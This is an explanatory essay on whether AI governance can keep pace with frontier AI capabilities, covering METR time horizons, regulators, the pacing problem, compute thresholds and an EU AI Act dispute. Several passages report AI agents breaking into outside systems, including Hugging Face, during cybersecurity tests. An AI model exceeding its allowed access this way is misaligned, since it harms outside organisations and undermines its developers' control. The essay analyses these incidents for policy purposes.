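# Can AI governance keep pace with AI capabilities, and what research capacity would it need?

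## Frontier AI and the bodies that govern it

AI governance is the laws, institutions and procedures that societies use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer legal questions and summarise a scientific paper, whereas older AI programs usually did one job each. A few companies build the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Here, a governor is any body with a public mandate to steer AI, whether a legislature, a regulator, a ministry or a state testing institute. Developers replace their models within months, while governors usually need years to change a law, which raises the question of whether governance can keep pace.

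### How developers build, test and release a model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's processing units (the "weights") to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer or correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. In the fourth stage, developers turn the model into a system by adding an interface, filters and tools. GPT-5, for example,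 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. Developers deploy the system in the fifth stage, then monitor and update it in the sixth.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company can release a better model without starting over. Bengio and colleagues note that developers increasingly make models more capable through post-training and by letting them compute for longer before answering. Developers can fine-tune a model repeatedly, with each round building on the last, without a new pre-training run. They can also train a smaller model cheaply on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation.

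One developer can therefore release several models in a year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the newer model's mixed reception in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these releases uses a new base model, because developers disclose little about how they train their models.

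Before releasing a model, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. Sometimes it also gives outside testers access before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, does much of this testing. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September 2026, through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model (METR, 2026). It used five tasks, mainly to assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own research. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also received the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer (METR, 2026).

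### Capability, deployment and harm

Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it a task. Deployment means making a model available for use to the public, to selected customers or only to the developer's own staff. Harm is damage to people, property or institutions. A rule can apply to any of the three, and the choice matters because a model can be capable long before the public sees it.

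The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of Anthropic's strongest models, which finished training between July and October 2026, were still unreleased in November, although the company's staff were using such models in their research. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. A rule that applied only at public release would not have covered any of these four models.

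AI systems can also cause harm before public release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. But developers have also deployed models with worrying capabilities without any known catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

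### The time horizon

Comparing how fast rules change with how fast AI models improve requires a measure of capability that stays meaningful across several generations of models. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

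A model has a 50% time horizon of eight hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a specialist eight hours. Speeding up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip takes a specialist about that long, according to a review of the paper on the blog emptysqua.re. The model may finish much sooner. The eight hours measure how hard the task is for a person and don't indicate how long the model can work unattended.

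METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed; for the rest it relies on estimates. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

*p(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

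where *p* is the probability of success and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, whatever the value of β. A stricter success rate gives a shorter horizon, and the difference is large. At the end of 2025 the best 50% horizon stood at about five hours, while Bengio and colleagues credited AI agents with "reliably" completing some programming tasks of about half an hour.

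| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
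| Claude Mythos Preview | charted May 2026 | about 16 hours or more | outside the reliable range |

The values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 edition of the measurements, which METR (2026) published with a larger set of tasks. They are slightly too high for the recent models because METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and its interval covers almost everything from a working day to a working week. For Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus gives a figure of up to 16 hours in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, so the number is best treated as a lower bound.

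*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, updates the earlier measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra now completes tasks that take a human about one work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures deserve some caution. In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

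### Why the doubling times differ

The doubling time is how long a measure of capability takes to double. The values quoted for the time horizon are about seven months, about four months and 89 days, all derived from METR's data. The January release shows how these values arise.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older models not retested) |
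| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Down each column, the trend gets steeper with later starting dates. METR rounds the long-run value to seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already mentioned a possible acceleration to four months in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, this was based on only six data points.

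The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, as the figures across a row show. On the new set, METR's estimate of GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, even though no model has changed. The 89-day figure is the most fragile of the three because it covers the shortest period and relies most on the noisiest estimates. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The March correction lowered the recent estimates, which should also lengthen this doubling time somewhat.

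A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, one of four months by 8, and one of 89 days by about 17. Four months seems the most defensible figure for recent years, because it is close to both the 131-day fit and the value reported in November. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of training, takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November value shows no such slowdown so far.

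AI time horizons are shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict extrapolations from the METR chart, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. That would put the 50% horizon on that work at a few hours at most, compared with the week reported for GPT-6 Astra. Naam is right that horizons on real work are shorter, but the same data show fast improvement, since the share was 23% in March. Governing bodies should therefore treat the time horizon as evidence of how fast AI is improving at well-specified software tasks, not as a forecast of which jobs it can do.

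### A second measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. GPT-5 scores about 150. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The rate is fairly steady, and Marcus, drawing on a chart by Naam, adds that even Claude Mythos Preview lay close to the trend.

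Steady growth on the index is compatible with exponential growth in the horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and an index that gains the same number of points each year forms a straight line on an ordinary one. The only disagreement is over whether the line has recently become steeper.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included unreleased models, using Anthropic's own version of the index. Its central estimate, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends heavily on method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when models from other companies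 are included. Public data support a steady pace since 2024, while one company's internal data point to an acceleration that outsiders cannot fully check.

### The governing bodies

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body with no regulatory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests leading models before and after their release and informs policymakers about the results.

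CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, is the US federal centre for testing AI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI until autumn 2026. Its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, were voluntary. Binding laws on frontier AI have come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act.

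The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's lead AI regulator and shares the work with other bodies, including the industry and public security ministries. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have no public mandate, so they do not govern AI, but the bodies that do govern it rely on their findings. METR gets most of its funding from philanthropy and receives free computing credits from the major AI companies, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. All these bodies differ widely in staff and budget.

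### The instruments

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, such as the EU's AI Act or SB 53. An agency rule fills in the detail under powers a statute grants. For example, seven Chinese agencies jointly issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI. A standard is a technical specification, usually written by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Companies may ignore it unless a law or contract refers to it. A code of practice describes how a company can meet a broader legal duty. The EU published one for general-purpose models in July 2025, and developers may sign it or demonstrate compliance by other means.

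A licence is permission that a company must get before it acts, such as the permission needed to operate a nuclear reactor. An audit is an outside check on whether a company obeys the law or keeps its promises. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to undergo an audit every year.

An emergency order takes effect at once and is usually temporary. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The authority relied on data protection law that had applied since 2018, so it needed no new rule about AI.

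## What it means for governance to keep pace

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. It is the subject of the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Gary Marchant argues that technologies are developing at an accelerating pace, while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, getting slower. As evidence of the acceleration, he cites the exponential growth of computing power and similar trends in DNA sequencing. He argues that this leaves some problems under increasingly obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight at all.

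One of Marchant's examples concerns air pollution. The US Congress tied the requirements for cutting ozone to the ozone standard of the time and made no allowance for a change in that standard, even though the same statute obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. The mismatch was therefore foreseeable. The law became outdated because scientific knowledge advanced, without any new product coming to market. Andrew Askland, who wrote the book's introduction, sees the same weakness in privacy rules, which often describe a technology as it was at an earlier stage.

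*Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) quotes a popular version of the problem from the writer Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally." This compares two things that have no common unit. Engineers can measure how fast a model's time horizon doubles, but doubling has no clear meaning for a statute. "Keeping pace" therefore needs a definition before anyone can judge whether governance is doing it.

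### Collingridge's dilemma

Writers often merge the pacing problem with an older idea from the British scholar David Collingridge. He argued in 1980 that society can still control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

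The pacing problem concerns relative speed, so a fast enough legislature would solve it, but Collingridge's dilemma would remain. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would still not know what to write in a technology's early years, and would still face entrenched interests later. Cars spread over decades, which gave governments plenty of time to legislate, but millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to limit their emissions.

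Marchant and Collingridge also propose different remedies. Marchant recommends faster rule-making, mandatory reviews and sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Collingridge wanted decisions to be reversible. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer many small units of production to a few large ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure. An essay on AI governance in Just Security also prefers reversible decisions to predictions of risk, but concedes that this may mean acting too late. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users in less than two months, which left little time between the first evidence of its effects and widespread dependence on it.

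Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, linked the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). The encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* quotes him as calling the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more stress on its social causes. This goes too far, because a governing body that treats them as one problem may focus only on speed and end up quickly passing rules based on guesses.

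Both halves of the dilemma are more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators often controlled new technologies well when they already understood how the harm came about, as with air pollutants from combustion. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where rare accidents are hard to predict but technically competent organisations run the systems and can build in several layers of protection. Frontier AI has some of this advantage, since only a few companies build the leading models. However, the article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases, a description that fits general-purpose models well.

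### Four readings of "keep pace"

Keeping pace can mean that rules change as fast as AI capabilities do, that they lag by no more than a fixed time, that they arrive before a particular harm, or that they stay effective without being updated as the technology changes. To see how much these meanings differ, suppose a regulator wants to stop AI models from helping novices make biological weapons. It requires developers to test every new model on a fixed set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, and to add safeguards before release if the model scores above a certain threshold.

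Under the same-rate reading, the governor would have to rewrite this test every few months. *The Moral Check*, a preprint by Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), presents a similar ideal, with automated checks that run "at the exact cycle speed" of deployment. That standard is reasonable for software, which can test each new version of a model as it appears, but it is a poor one for the law itself. A new model may be much better at programming and no better at virology, in which case a new test achieves nothing. Companies and courts also need to predict what the law requires, and Askland counts predictability among the things that make law useful. Nor does frequent revision guarantee safety, because the governor could update its rule every month and still have introduced the first version a year too late.

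A fixed limit on the lag is easier to check. The governor might promise that its questions will never be more than six months behind the latest models. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a looser form of this pattern in environmental law, where regulation often trails innovation and then catches up. According to the article, the pattern succeeds only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. A six-month lag would probably be tolerable for a rule on AI-written spam. It could be disastrous for the bioweapons rule, since an epidemic could spread before the next revision and no later rule could undo the deaths.

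For such a harm, a rule needs to take effect before anyone can use a model to cause it. Whether a legislature meets that deadline depends on when it starts as well as how fast it works. Nobody knows when the deadline is. Even the developers that added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 could not tell whether their models could already be used to cause such harm, although they had full access to them. Policymakers must also decide which event the rule should precede. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so a rule that takes effect a week later comes after the main chance to prevent the harm.

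Askland argues against waiting to regulate a technology until it is nearly ready for the public. Officials who start late must learn everything at once, which can delay useful products, and the technology may by then be "locked in", or so closely connected to other systems that it is very hard to change. Collingridge makes the same point about late control, and it applies especially to a harm that may occur only once.

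Other rules can stay the same while the technology changes. A law against making biological weapons applies whether the maker learned from a textbook or a chatbot. The Just Security essay claims more broadly that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time. The physical side of a threat also changes less than the software. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the general point that even disruptive innovation leaves the periodic table intact. Someone who gets advice from a better model still needs biological material and equipment, and regulators can control access to those without knowing which model gave the advice.

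Drafters can also make a new rule more durable by specifying a result. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead) studies rules that set a level of performance and leave the means to the company. In the bioweapons case, such a rule would forbid the release of any model that substantially raises a novice's chance of making a weapon. It contains no list of questions that could go out of date. But someone must still test whether a particular model raises that chance, and the tests will need regular replacement. Durable wording therefore moves much of the updating from the legislature to the testers.

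Governing bodies should aim to act before severe and irreversible harms occur. Since they rarely know when that will be, a practical substitute is to limit how long governance lags behind capabilities, with shorter limits for worse harms. Durable rules help because they need less updating. Interpreting "keeping pace" as governance changing at the same rate as capabilities is mainly useful for automated checks.

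### How far a rule falls behind

A simple formula shows how quickly a lag becomes a large gap in capability. It is illustrative arithmetic and makes no forecast. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and a rule takes *T* months to make, counted from the date of the evidence its drafters use to the day it takes effect. On that day the rule applies to models that are

2^(*T*/*d*)

times as capable as those the drafters studied. Now suppose the governor brings a revised version into force every *R* months, and each version also takes *T* months to make. Just before a new version replaces the old one, the evidence behind the old one is *T* + *R* months old. The worst misfit between the rule and the models is therefore

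2^((*T* + *R*)/*d*)

METR's time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, if a rule takes a year to make, the time horizon will be 8 times longer when the rule takes effect than when work on it began. If the rule is revised every two years, that factor will reach 512 before the next version arrives.

| Procedure | *T* (months) | *R* (months) | Misfit on the first day, *d* = 4 | Worst misfit, *d* = 4 | Worst misfit, *d* = 7 |
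|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rule | 12 | 24 | 8 | 512 | about 35 |
| Fast rule | 3 | 6 | about 1.7 | about 4.8 | about 2.4 |
| Separate decision on each model within a month | 1 | 0 | about 1.2 | about 1.2 | about 1.1 |

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, *d*. Increasing *d* from four months to seven cuts the slow rule's worst misfit from 512 to about 35. With 89 days, the shortest and least reliable of METR's estimates, the worst misfit would exceed 5,000. Any single figure for how far the law has fallen behind therefore depends on a strong assumption about *d*.

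A month saved in drafting reduces the misfit as much as a month saved between revisions. In the slow example, however, most of the misfit comes from the two-year wait between revisions. If the governor revised the rule every year and still took a year to draft each version, the worst misfit would fall from 512 to 64. Halving the drafting time but keeping the two-year interval would reduce it only to about 180. Late evidence also adds to the misfit. If officials learn what a model can do four months after its developer does, they are already a full doubling behind when they start drafting.

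Only the ratio of *T* + *R* to *d* matters. A governor can halve the slow rule's 36 months to 18, or companies can slow down until capability doubles every eight months instead of every four, and in either case the worst misfit is about 23. The formula also works in reverse. To keep the worst misfit below a factor *m*, the governor needs

*T* + *R* ≤ *d* × log₂(*m*)

To keep the misfit within a factor of two, a governor must fit its drafting time and revision interval together into one capability doubling time, currently about four months. A governor that needs 36 months could do this only if capability took three years to double. Few legislatures could work within four months, and a three-year doubling time would require an enormous slowdown, so governors would probably need some combination of faster rulemaking and slower capability growth, or would have to accept a larger misfit.

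The doubling time in the formula depends on what companies spend and which models they decide to train, and governments can influence both. People usually discuss the pacing problem without treating the doubling time as adjustable. *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* traces part of the worry to technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt.

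The formula has serious limits. A model with a time horizon 512 times as long isn't 512 times as dangerous. Nine doublings would also extend a one-week time horizon to about ten working years, far beyond anything METR has measured. The same three years at the recent pace would add about 42 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sounds much less alarming. Both numbers describe the same kind of progress, and neither measures how much harm a model could do.

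Risk may also rise in steps. A model that can explain nine of the ten stages of making a pathogen may give a novice little help, while a slightly better one that can also explain the tenth may give a great deal. The bioweapons rule could survive several doublings and then fail after a small improvement in one critical ability. A governor that tracked only the average trend would miss this, so it needs to know which abilities matter for each harm.

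Many rules don't depend on capability. A duty to report serious incidents and a ban on fraud work equally well for weak and strong models. A rule can also go out of date while capability stands still, for example because companies find a loophole or the public becomes less willing to accept a risk. *Regulation Is a Verb* (Coglianese, 2023) lists five kinds of change that regulators face: changes in the world, in goals and values, in knowledge, in behaviour, and in their own tools and tactics. The formula covers only part of the first kind.

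### Measuring whether governance keeps pace

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, describes regulation as an attempt to change behaviour in order to improve outcomes. Evidence that governance is keeping pace can therefore come from three places: what the governing body puts in, how companies behave, and what happens to the problem.

Inputs include money, staff and the number of rules in force, as well as the drafting time and revision interval in the formula. They are the easiest measures to count but the weakest evidence that governance is keeping pace. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) warns that a policy can be on the books with few resources behind it, and recommends collecting budget data to see whether it has a chance to work. A governor could update the bioweapons test every three months and still employ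 nobody who can check the answers. Similarly, a count of new AI laws doesn't show whether anyone can enforce them.

Company behaviour is more informative. The governor could record what share of new models developers tested before release, how often they delayed a release after a bad result, and whether their safeguards held when outside experts tried to break them. These figures would show when companies ignore a rule, but not when they follow a rule that tests for the wrong thing, which is the failure we would expect from the pacing problem.

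Outcomes come closest to what the public cares about. In The Regulatory Review in 2012, Coglianese recommended indicators of the ultimate problem whenever possible. He prefers net benefits, which are all of a rule's good effects minus all its bad ones. If evaluators can't put a monetary value on the benefits, they can compare the cost per unit of improvement or, failing that, measure the improvement alone. They also need to show that the rule caused the change. For this, Coglianese ranks randomised experiments highest, followed by statistical studies of existing data and then careful comparisons of similar cases.

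This kind of evaluation is difficult for AI. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would say little about whether the bioweapons rule works. A randomised experiment on the rule itself is hardly conceivable, and comparisons between countries are weak because the leading models reach many of them at about the same time. Aviation offers a partial solution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the industry carefully tracks failures that kill nobody, which gives it far more data than crashes alone would. Officials could similarly count how often testers get a model to give dangerous laboratory advice despite its safeguards. A rise after a new release would be evidence that the rule had fallen behind, possibly before anyone had used the model to cause harm.

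## The argument that governance must change as fast as AI, and the objections

People who want governance to speed up usually make their case in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. AI capabilities change quickly and unpredictably.
2. The risks change with them, and so do the measures that work against those risks.
3. A rule that no longer fits the technology does costly damage, some of it hard to reverse.
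4. Existing procedures cannot adapt the rules in time.

The conclusion is that governments need new methods of governing and must develop them at a rate comparable to AI progress. Even if all four premises are true, they show only that present procedures are too slow. Showing that the rates must be comparable would require a stronger version of the second premise, in which nearly every advance in capability makes some rule obsolete.

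Bengio and colleagues state the first and fourth premises almost word for word. They write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so they do not draw the conclusion. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, draws it in *The closing window for AI governance*. It points out that the AI Act took over three years to pass and will be difficult to amend. It wants policy processes that can evaluate and adapt rules rapidly, and much deeper technical expertise inside government.

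### Fast capabilities and slower adoption

There is strong evidence that AI is advancing quickly. CFG cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the two gives a 12- to 15-fold annual increase in effective computing power.

The claim that AI capabilities are unpredictable is weaker. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes the "scaling laws" that let developers forecast roughly how well a model will perform from the data and computing power they put into it. Companies have invested billions based on these forecasts. However, the laws predict average performance, and models sometimes acquire specific abilities that nobody forecast.

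Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object that how fast governance must change depends on how quickly people adopt AI, rather than on how quickly its capabilities improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. The speed of adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change their habits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. If AI follows the same course, its effects on society will arrive slowly enough for ordinary institutions to respond.

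Adoption figures support both sides. Bengio and colleagues find that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million now using leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such figures by arguing that many users do very little with the technology. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the results implied that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

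Their argument works well for harms that depend on mass use, such as job losses or the effects of chatbots on schools, but less well for harms that need only one user or developer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test, before any public release. Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change, both camps agreed that governments must build the capacity to track and understand what the AI industry is doing. Slow adoption gives governments more time to write many rules, but it is not a reason to delay finding out what the models can do.

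### A threshold that developers outgrew

The second premise can be tested on a specific rule. Legislators who wanted to regulate only the most powerful models needed a way to identify them, and they chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra safety duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

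Caputo explains that the threshold seemed sensible because capability came mainly from larger training runs, which needed scarce chips that governments could track. Only a few rich companies could afford such runs, so the threshold also spared small firms and ordinary users.

Then developers found another source of capability. In September 2024, three months after the EU adopted the Act, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which computes for longer before it answers. The legal thresholds do not include computing at the time of use, called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 if the system uses longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

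A short derivation shows why the two quantities can drift so far apart. Let *N* be the number of weights in a model and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, and producing one token takes about 2*N*. Developers who train efficiently increase *D* in proportion to *N*. Training compute *C* therefore grows with *N*², while

inference compute ∝ *N* ∝ √*C*

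Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos use this relation in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). They estimate that the efficient level of inference for a model trained on 10^24 FLOP is around 10^11. A developer could increase inference a thousandfold, to 10^14, and the compute counted under the law would still be 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos identify other ways to stay below the compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing ones, or expand a finished model into a larger one. Expansion saves 20% to 76% of the computing power. To catch it, they suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

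Inference compute is harder to account for, because a regulator would struggle to say which operations to add up. Several operators can run parts of the same reasoning separately, possibly without knowing of one another, according to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). They can also store intermediate results for later use, and an agent that keeps learning while it works makes training hard to separate from inference. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that have had the extra training needed to use large amounts of inference compute.

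The thresholds no longer reliably separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but they still catch many of the most capable models. Ord notes that the loophole is limited, because someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much inference could probably not use most of it well. Gains flatten out until researchers find ways to extend them. Caputo, writing in January 2025, thought that larger training runs might be reaching their limits, but a year later Bengio and colleagues found that more computing power in initial training was still improving models.

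The AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. Caputo expects officials to rely on the compute threshold anyway, because it is the only clear cutoff and the AI Office has few staff to examine borderline models. Even so, the case supports only part of the second premise. The threshold became outdated as a way to find risky models, but the risks that worried legislators, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, stayed the same. The Act already requires the Commission to update the threshold without waiting for a new law.

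### Does the AI Act apply during testing?

The EU's dispute over testing accidents is about what the law covers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

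Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, rejects this. He told AFP, in a report carried by The New Indian Express, that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" against any provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the EU's internal market. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

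Both sides can cite the Act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The difficult case is a test that the developer meant to keep isolated but that accidentally reached real companies. Lawmakers evidently had planned experiments in mind when they excluded real-world testing from the exemption. On the other hand, developers of the most capable models must assess the risk that those models escape human control, and they can hardly do that without controlling their own tests.

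The Commission has not yet settled the question by enforcing the Act. Its power to impose fines began only on 2 August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed it. In late August it sent AI companies more than 30 requests for information, though Arab48 notes that these are not findings of a violation. In November it was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

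This case gives the second premise more support than the compute threshold does. Benifei himself says the Act correctly anticipated agents going rogue. But the danger now arose in a different place, since a model could attack outsiders while its developer was still testing it. If the Commission's reading prevails, the EU can deal with that by interpreting the existing Act, perhaps within months. If the lawmakers are right, the EU needs new legislation, and the slow procedure matters a great deal.

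### Rules that need no tracking

Some legal scholars think governments create this problem for themselves by regulating technology at all. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argues in *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* (2013) that "technology" is a poor regulatory target. Governments intervene because of harms, risks or unfair markets, and those reasons usually apply whatever tools people use. A law that names a technique or a number of FLOP is tied to the engineering of the time when it was written.

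Liability takes this idea furthest, because a court that asks whether a developer took reasonable care can judge a 2030 model by what is known in 2030, without any amendment to the law. Under strict liability the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the court has less technical detail to examine. A study for the European Parliament recommends strict liability for high-risk AI. It concludes that neither the EU's revised product liability rules nor the proposed AI Liability Directive would have been sufficient, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

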